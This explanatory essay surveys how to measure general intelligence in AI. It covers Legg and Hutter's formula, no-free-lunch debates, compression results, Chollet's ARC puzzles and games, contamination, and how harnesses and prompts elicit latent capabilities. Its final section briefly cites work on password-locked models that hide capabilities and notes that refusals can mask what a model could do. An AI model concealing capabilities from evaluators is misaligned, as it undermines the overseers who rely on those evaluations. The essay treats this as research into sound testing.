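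*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing among explanations that fit the evidence, and it doesn't imply that success in simple environments is more valuable to anyone. For example, a buyer who wants help running a hospital, which is a very complex environment, has little interest in how well a system plays button games.

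Legg and Hutter doubt that people would score very high, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might not score much lower than people.

Legg and Veness point out that a test's designer could adjust the reference machine to meet this objection. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would need only short programs to describe realistic situations. At the extreme, the machine would simulate the world, with each challenge as likely as it is in real life. Such a test would be far more useful to a buyer, but it would be much harder to build, and its designers would again have to decide which tasks count.

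### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Goldfeder and colleagues cited the "no free lunch" theorems as a reason to doubt that any system can be general. As a simple example, suppose an agent has seen the binary digits 000 and must predict the next one. If the sequences 0000 and 0001 are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time. The theorems extend this result to all learning and search problems, provided every possible problem is equally likely.

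Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to Υ, because Υ gives simple environments more weight. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the theorem does not describe real problems either. Almost all of the datasets it treats as equally likely are patternless, like the coin tosses, whereas real datasets are highly compressible. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks designed for computer vision on small images made from tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. The networks learned real patterns, even though neighbouring cells in a table have no spatial relationship. The language model GPT-3 also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences, as did untrained language models with random settings. A shared bias towards simplicity could explain why one kind of network works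 in so many fields.

Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, objects to this kind of argument in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). The theorems show that any claim that one method is better than another rests on an assumption about which problems occur. He says they were never a recommendation to treat all problems as equally likely. Showing that real problems are not equally likely does not identify the best method, and in his view the researchers who use algorithmic information theory to refute the theorems have only assumed a different weighting of problems.

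Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who choose among the same learning methods. One picks the method that does best on data held back from training, and the other picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. Preferring the first scientist, as any sensible person would, therefore assumes something about the world. Testing AI systems on held-out tasks relies on the same assumption.

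The no-free-lunch theorem for search holds only under very restrictive conditions. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a version in which all methods perform equally well on average only if every problem in the set is equally likely and every rearrangement of a problem's values is also in the set. Practical sets of problems are unlikely to contain all these rearrangements. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of a mountain range produces noise instead of another mountain range.

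Simplicity weights also have limited benefit. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, studied the search for the input that gives an unknown function its highest value, such as the mixture of chemicals that cures the most patients. When simpler functions are more likely, some methods beat others on average, but no method that a computer can run does much better than trying inputs at random.

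The theorems therefore rule out a system that is better than its rivals on every conceivable problem, but a system could still be good at nearly everything people ask of it.

### From the formula to practical tests

Levin's complexity, Kt, avoids the problem of programs that never stop by counting running time as well as length. A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and Kt is the lowest score of any program that produces the required output. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30, and a 25-bit program that takes 16 steps scores 25 + 4 = 29. If these were the only programs that produced the output, Kt would be 29, while K, which counts only length, would be 20. A tester can calculate Kt because they can stop running any program once its score exceeds the lowest found so far.

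In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test, which consists of letter sequences of known complexity. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x alternates between two sequences and has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g. Every item has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, so the correct answer depends less on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the test were intuitively reasonable.

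Constructing the C-test takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. The test also leaves out exploration, because the test-taker's answers never affect what comes next. It is a weak measure of generality because a specialist can do well on it. In the letter-series experiment described earlier, programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capabilities but could do nothing else. A high score therefore shows that a system is good at finding patterns in sequences, and a tester can infer more only if they already know that the system is not a sequence specialist.

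In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an interactive "anytime" test, so called because a tester could stop it at any point and still have an estimate of intelligence. They intended it for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials. The test samples environments at random, and its rewards are balanced so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

In 2011, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a simplified interactive test to people and programs. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and a fixed path determined which states brought rewards or punishments. People did no better than Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each state. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of the environments suited algorithms better than people. If so,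 the result illustrates the worry about simple environments in practice, because a test on which people do no better than a small lookup table misses most of what makes people general.

Legg and Veness's own test estimates Υ directly. Each environment is a program in a tiny language with eight basic symbols, plus one they added for randomness. The computer writes each program by picking symbols at random until the program is complete. Longer programs come up less often, so the tester can average an agent's rewards without calculating complexity. The test discards any program that computes for more than 1,000 steps in one turn. A random switch reverses the rewards in half the environments, so the random agent averages zero.

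They ran most agents on 10,000 sampled environments. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order, with the random agent lowest, several versions of Q-learning in between, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, highest. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because it learns slowly, but the order of the other agents stayed the same. Small changes to the reference machine made no important difference.

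This is evidence against the worst fears about reference machines, but it comes from variations on one machine. The agents were also all general learners of increasing sophistication, the easiest group for such a test to rank. A chess engine, a speech transcription model and a protein-structure predictor would all score about zero. The test would correctly separate them from general learners, but it would not measure what each could do.

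### Why prediction is compression

Compression gives a more practical link between Kolmogorov complexity and modern AI. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form a program that prints the original data. Their combined length is therefore an upper bound on the data's complexity, and a better compressor captures more of the data's patterns.

A good predictor can always serve as a good compressor. The ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol to which the model gave probability p. If a model gives the next letter a probability of 1/2, storing that letter takes one bit. If it gives the letter a probability of 1/256, storing it takes eight bits, the same as storing it uncompressed.

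Arithmetic coding compresses whole messages to almost exactly this length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the method by encoding the word AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a share equal to its probability. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.45. The coder then divides that interval among the possible second letters, and choosing I leaves 0.09–0.36. After all four letters, the interval runs from about 0.322 to 0.341. The coder stores the digits of a binary fraction inside this interval, here 0101010, which takes seven bits, compared with 32 for the uncompressed word. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the word.

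Better predictions leave a wider final interval, which takes fewer bits to specify. Training a language model minimises the same quantity, the total of −log₂ p over the training text, so it also trains a compressor. Any compressor can also be used to predict, by taking the continuation that adds the fewest bits as the most likely.

Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of AI in 1999. As Legg and Hutter recount, people could predict English well enough to compress it to about one bit per character, while the best programs of the time needed about 1.5. Good prediction requires knowledge of grammar and facts and some grasp of an argument, so the compression score reflects many abilities. However, Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI.

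### A text model that compressed images and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested whether language models could compress data unlike anything in their training. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut it into 2,048-byte pieces, and converted the pixels and sound samples into text characters. They compared the models with gzip, a general compressor, and with PNG and FLAC, standard formats for images and audio. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model.

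| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |
| PNG | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 103.2 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

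Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained on books, websites and computer code, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4% of the original size for images and 16.4% for speech. Chinchilla also beat the 58.5% that PNG achieved on whole images. A small model with 3.2 million parameters compressed text well but more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

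All the models learned from text, but only the large ones could find patterns in pixels and sound. They did so without further training, by picking up regularities from the earlier part of each piece, and they compressed longer pieces better. A model trained on data in a single format can therefore have abilities that extend beyond that format.

But the ability involved is fairly basic. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a model can exploit that without recognising anything in the picture. When Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of an image and had it generate the rest, its output was incoherent, although less noisy than gzip's. Likewise, a model that can compress speech may not be able to transcribe it. The experiment shows that the model can find patterns across formats, but a tester would need other evidence to conclude that it can see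 or hear.

The results also change greatly if the model counts as part of the compressed file, as the definition of Kolmogorov complexity requires. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the total is about 140 times the size of the original data. Based on the figures for uncut images, Chinchilla would need to compress roughly 1.3 terabytes of images before its savings over PNG matched the size of its parameters.

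Whether to count the model's size depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone who wants to use a system cares about what it can do, however large it is, and Legg and Hutter define intelligence without regard to computing resources. But a compressor that stored the test data inside itself could reproduce it from an almost empty file without learning anything general. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorization may explain part of its result on text. Its results on images and speech are harder to explain that way. Delétang and colleagues think the training text is unlikely to have contained such data in encoded form.

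A compression score still depends on the choice of data, just as an average benchmark score depends on the choice of tasks. No compressor can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, and one that shortens some files must lengthen others. A tester using compression to measure generality has to decide how much text, sound, imagery and other data to include, and that decision can change which of two models ranks higher.

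## Learning unfamiliar tasks as the mark of generality

A company could buy a thousand specialist programs and connect them to a switchboard that passes each request to the right one. One program plays chess, another transcribes speech, and another predicts protein structures. If a tester's list contained exactly the thousand task families these programs cover, the combined system would have a breadth of 100%. But if a customer asked it to play a card game invented last week, the switchboard would have no program to send the request to, and the company would have to hire an engineer to write a new one.

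Most people could pick up the card game in a few hands. A breadth score doesn't capture this difference because it measures only what a system can already do. Another approach treats generality as the ability to learn tasks that nobody prepared the system for. A hospital whose needs are all on the list can ignore the distinction, but it matters to a buyer whose needs will change, or to a regulator who wants to know whether a system could do things nobody has tried yet.

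### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did for chess, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. In his extreme example, a program stores situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough recorded play, it could master any video game, but it would have learned nothing useful for other tasks.

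OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out how much the tester values each task, and averaging over the ways practice might go, a task contributes:

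generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are each measured as a fraction of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the part that the system's starting state supplies. Experience is the part that practice supplies, and information counts again if the system needs to see it again to learn it. Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing when the starting state is combined with the simplest program that gets every practice example right.

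For example, suppose a learner has to label numbers as true or false, and practises on −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails if the test contains −0.1 and the correct label is true, but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. A task with generalisation difficulty requires more than the simplest rule that fits the practice examples.

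The table shows hypothetical systems on one new task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The fast learner starts with 200 of those bits and gets the other 800 from practice.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner, which needs repetition | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Learner with a head start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
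| Switchboard with a program for the task | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switchboard without one | – | – | – | 0, because it never learns the task |

The formula measures learning and gives no credit for knowledge, so the switchboard scores zero whether or not the task is on its list. But the learner with a head start scores lower than the slow learner, although many buyers would prefer the one with the head start. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is nothing more than that.

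Nobody can compute the formula, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. For practical use, Chollet advises comparing systems that start with similar knowledge by how much practice each needs to reach a fixed standard of skill.

The tester still has to choose the tasks. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale and thinks tests should use tasks that matter to people, since human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

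### New to the system or new to its developers

An image classifier that recognises cats in photographs it has never seen shows what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation, because the photographs are new to the system even though its developer expected cat photographs. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would show this ability in household work. When the switchboard company adds its 1,001st program, the system gains a skill only because an engineer learned how to do the task.

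The distinction is hard to apply to language models because their developers train them on so much text that nobody knows everything in it. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas considers even the first large language models general, because they learned only to predict the next word and could then do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. This range of abilities is good evidence that the models were not narrow, but weaker evidence that they could learn new tasks, since the training text may have contained examples of most of those things.

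Testers also need to decide what counts as the learner. A training method that can learn several board games is more general than the chess network it produces, which can only play chess. A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, and developers can also retrain it. A fair comparison has to state which kind of learning it allows.

### Holding out whole task families

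Suppose a benchmark has 50 task families with 20 tasks each. If a tester hides a random fifth of the tasks, about 16 from each family remain for practice, and a program that copies answers from similar tasks may do well on the hidden ones. If the tester instead hides ten whole families, the number of hidden tasks is the same, but the program has no similar tasks to copy from.

The result is less precise than one from 200 independent tasks, because a system tends to pass or fail tasks in the same family together. If it passes six of the ten hidden families, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. Treating the 200 tasks as independent would understate the error at 3.5 points.

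In FLAN, an early language-model experiment from 2021, Google researchers sorted dozens of datasets into groups such as translation and common-sense reasoning. They trained a model to follow instructions in all groups but one, then tested it on the group they had left out. The training improved the model's results on that group. However, the model had previously learned from a large collection of web text, so it may have already encountered the kinds of tasks that were left out of its instruction training.

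Chollet suggests applying the idea to games. Developers would train a system on one game, and an independent tester would then give it several secret variants with different rules. The score would depend on how much practice the system needed to reach a set standard in each variant. New levels of the same game would not be enough, because developers could prepare for them by generating more levels of their own.

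### Puzzles made from coloured grids

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019 with 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair follows from the first by an unstated rule. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second one exactly, including its size. Every puzzle has a different rule, so each is its own small task family. In one puzzle a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and in another the solver has to find the shape that appears most often.

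The puzzles use no language or facts about the world. They assume only "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists believe people are born with or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have insides and outsides. This restriction is meant to give people and machines the same starting knowledge.

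Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, using a method that adjusts the model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best 2025 entry scored 24%. Yi-Chia Chen won the first Grand Prize in December 2026 with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

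In 2019 Chollet predicted that a system that matched people on these puzzles could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called the claim highly speculative. Later specialist solvers give reason to doubt it. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and another with 76,000 parameters and no earlier training that scored 20%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

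These systems are far too small to do most of what a chatbot does. They support the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the test may measure skill at only one kind of puzzle. A high score is therefore much better evidence of generality when nobody built the system for the test.

### How a secret test becomes familiar

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a system's training data. The simplest kind is a leaked answer, which testers can prevent by keeping the test tasks secret. Chollet and colleagues describe a subtler kind, in which a developer has a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, then checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. After practising on millions of these puzzles, the model is likely to have seen something similar to a hidden one, even if nobody has leaked it.

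Chollet and colleagues think this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether by accident or on purpose. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt they used for Google's Gemini 3 mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, Gemini nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that helped, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect.

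People can also build knowledge of a test's format into the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Researchers at Duke University designed a harness while working with three games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game but stayed at 0% on a fifth. The harness supplied strategies that suited only some games, so a good score with it partly reflected the researchers' ingenuity.

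The foundation therefore excludes from its official ranking any system prepared specially for the test. It also makes the hidden games different in kind from the public ones, because hiding more examples of the same kind no longer keeps a test unfamiliar.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to work out that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. 25 of the games are public and 110 are hidden.

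The designers wanted every game to require something new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions are 400 lines each, the games are too similar if a joint program needs 400 lines or fewer. Comparing program lengths gives testers a way to separate task families without relying only on intuition.

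The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. No one saw the same game twice, and about ten people tried each game. A game qualified only if at least two people completed it. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person can. Figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that players completed the public games, which are the easier ones, in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. One of these games had 14 players, and only two completed it.

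The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure is the median among first-time players who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who didn't finish. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's figure but changed this because one lucky run could set the standard. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure.

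Suppose people need ten actions on each of five levels. A system takes 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions on the first four and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.06 and 0. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* weights the levels from 1 to 5, so the game score is 2.5/15, or 17%, although the system completed four of the five levels. A system can therefore score low because it takes more actions than people need, as well as because it fails levels.

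### From under 1% to human-level efficiency

The best models scored no more than 0.5% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined recordings of two models from that spring. The models often noticed what a single action did but could not turn it into a rule for the whole game. In the bucket game, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the bucket turn by its fourth step and the paint pour by its sixth, but never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

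The models also treated new games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following rules that did not apply. In another game, Opus completed the first level with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck. Success on one task did not show that the model had learned anything it could use on the next.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score on hidden games had reached 7.78% by July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its earlier reasoning. With that reasoning preserved, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

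Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they learned to complete the games. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained.

The result shows that a model can learn unfamiliar rules from very little practice. The inability to do this was the main weakness Chollet identified in 2019. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but says it does not prove that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The games are much simpler and more predictable than most real work, because they are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal.

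The score also covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts experience within the game but not the knowledge a model brings to it. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a system should not take such a test if it has more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, and a model trained on much of the internet has far more than core knowledge. The AI researcher Joscha Bach makes a similar objection in Musser's article, saying that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people while having read far less.

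The score also doesn't penalize computing between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Whether to count prior knowledge and computing depends on what the tester wants to know, as does whether to count a model's size in a compression test.

### What remains after a test is saturated

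Once a system gets a near-perfect score, the test can't be used to compare better systems. A test also becomes more familiar the longer its format is public. ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, more than a year before Astra's result. Exposure alone cannot explain that result, because earlier models also had time to learn the format and still scored under 8%. But nobody can tell from the result how Astra would have done if the format had been new to it.

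The clearest evidence of generality comes from giving a new kind of test, on the day it is published, to models whose training had already ended. A tester could record that first score and treat later ones as weaker evidence. This requires a steady supply of new kinds of tests, and ARC Prize is already considering tests of open-ended innovation and of systems that improve themselves.

Chollet's criterion also depends on a supply of new tests. He has written that general intelligence will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". This avoids tying the definition to one benchmark, but whether the criterion appears to be met depends on how hard people search for such tasks. Finding none after years of well-funded searching would be much stronger evidence than finding none in a week. ARC-AGI-1 remained useful for about five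 years and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months, so such tasks seem to be getting harder to find, at least among puzzles on a screen.

A saturated test can still be useful if it predicts something else. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict success at other activities. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. But the same model did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of the research tasks described earlier, so learning a small game quickly is evidently not enough for that kind of work.

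### Could a system from 1911 discover general relativity?

Unfamiliar tasks can also come from history. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. No amount of this training text could contain the answer. Success would also be far more impressive than a high score on puzzles, because the system would have to find new concepts as well as apply a rule.

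Passing this test would be strong evidence of originality in physics, but failing it would show almost nothing about breadth or the ability to learn ordinary tasks. Almost every person who has ever lived would fail, including people who can learn hundreds of ordinary jobs. The cutoff also matters. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects and had used it to predict that gravity bends light, so a system trained on those papers would start partway to the theory.

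*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published before 1931. The researchers showed versions of different sizes a few example programs in Python, a language created decades later, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share of the problems, and that share grew slowly with model size.

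All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, a modest case of learning outside the training data. Models with the same design but trained on the modern web did far better.

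Even here, contamination was hard to avoid. The model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a later editor's introduction. Modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. Levine and colleagues also used a current Claude model to score talkie's answers during its conversational training, which gave it some modern habits. Anyone running the 1911 test would have to show that no such hints had reached the model.

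The limited supply of text is another obstacle. *GPT-1905*, a model with an even earlier cutoff, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and a 1911 cutoff would leave even less text. If a model with the 1911 cutoff failed to derive general relativity, the shortage of text could be as much the cause as the training method.

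## Capabilities a model has but does not show

A model can fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the test did not bring it out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example of the second. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, the test built from unfamiliar video games. It scored 38.3% after OpenAI's researchers changed two settings in the harness, without retraining the model.

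A latent capability is one that a model has but tests have not yet brought out. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, software and extra training to bring it out. A system that seems narrow in tests may have latent capabilities that better elicitation would reveal.

### What it takes to have a capability

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired speaker can garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). In their example, a man who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries keeps that ability in a badly lit room, even if he makes more mistakes there.

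By a simple definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds in at least one set-up. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers understand capability this way, but they object that it counts coincidences as successes. If a user tells a chatbot to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the chatbot gives the right answer without doing the addition. Memorised answers cause the same problem. Researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on those pairs would be weak evidence of causal reasoning.

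This is why their definition of a capability requires the model to succeed reliably, in some set-up, when it "tries". An output counts as a try if it is best explained as an attempt at the task. To check whether an answer is an attempt at addition, a tester can change 23 to 24 and see whether the answer changes, as it should. The chatbot that always says 57 fails this check. The tester then changes "+" to "plus", which should leave the answer the same.

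The tester then ignores outputs that were not attempts. If a model refuses 70 of 100 chemistry questions and gets 27 of the other 30 right, its overall score is 27%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. The 90% figure is the better guide to what the model could do if someone bypassed its refusals. However, the 30 questions may have been the easy ones, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts.

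If a developer trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could ever make it attempt hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability. But under the definition it may still have the ability, because the definition depends only on whether the model would succeed if it tried. To fix this, Harding and Sharadin suggest counting only actions that the model has some real chance of taking.

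The condition makes it harder to show that a narrow system lacks a capability. A speech transcription model given a recording of "what is 23 plus 34?" writes down the question. This is a good transcription, but the model hasn't attempted the arithmetic, so the output is little evidence of whether it could add. The tester has to look for a set-up in which the model does attempt addition, and can conclude that the capability is missing only after a thorough search.

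### Ways of bringing a capability out

The easiest method is to change the prompt. A tester can reword the question, ask the model to reason step by step, or take the best of many answers. Changing how the text is split into fragments before the model reads it can also help. Harding and Sharadin cite work in which this significantly improved language models' results on Chollet's grid puzzles.

A prompt can also supply the capability it is meant to reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) exclude such prompts and count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary.

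Testers can also put solved examples in the prompt. Much of their effect seems to be elicitation, though they might also teach the model something. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement that came from many correctly labelled ones. If accuracy was 50% with no examples and 90% with many correct ones, random labels would bring it to between 71% and 87%. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so these examples must help in some other way, such as by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

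ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help. What a success shows about the model depends on the tool. If a model can multiply large numbers only with a calculator, the calculator does the multiplying, but a model that writes its own program to find routes has shown that it can program.

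Light fine-tuning changes the model itself, but only slightly. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. That leaves little room for new knowledge, so the model probably already had most of what it needed.

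*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained more than methods that used no correct labels. The paper suggests that the larger runs probably taught the model something new.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* groups elicitation methods into prompting, which includes the software around the model, and fine-tuning for a particular capability. It notes that prompting is convenient because testers can use one model for many evaluations. A test of narrowness may cover 60 task families, and testers would have to fine-tune the model separately for each, so broad tests are likely to rely on prompting, even though it is weaker than fine-tuning.

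### The same model in two harnesses

OpenAI's researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the model had done well at other video games. They found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

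The researchers kept Sol's reasoning from one move to the next. Instead of dropping old messages, they used compaction, which replaces the early part of a long record with a summary. These two changes nearly tripled Sol's score and cut the text it generated to a sixth of the previous amount. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's settings for retained reasoning and compaction.

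| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two columns differ by 37 percentage points, but the low-effort scores differ by more than 80. A tester with only the standard harness and a small budget would have badly underestimated what Astra could do. The tester would also have spent more, because the low-effort run cost $38,166 in the standard harness and $21,298 with OpenAI's settings.

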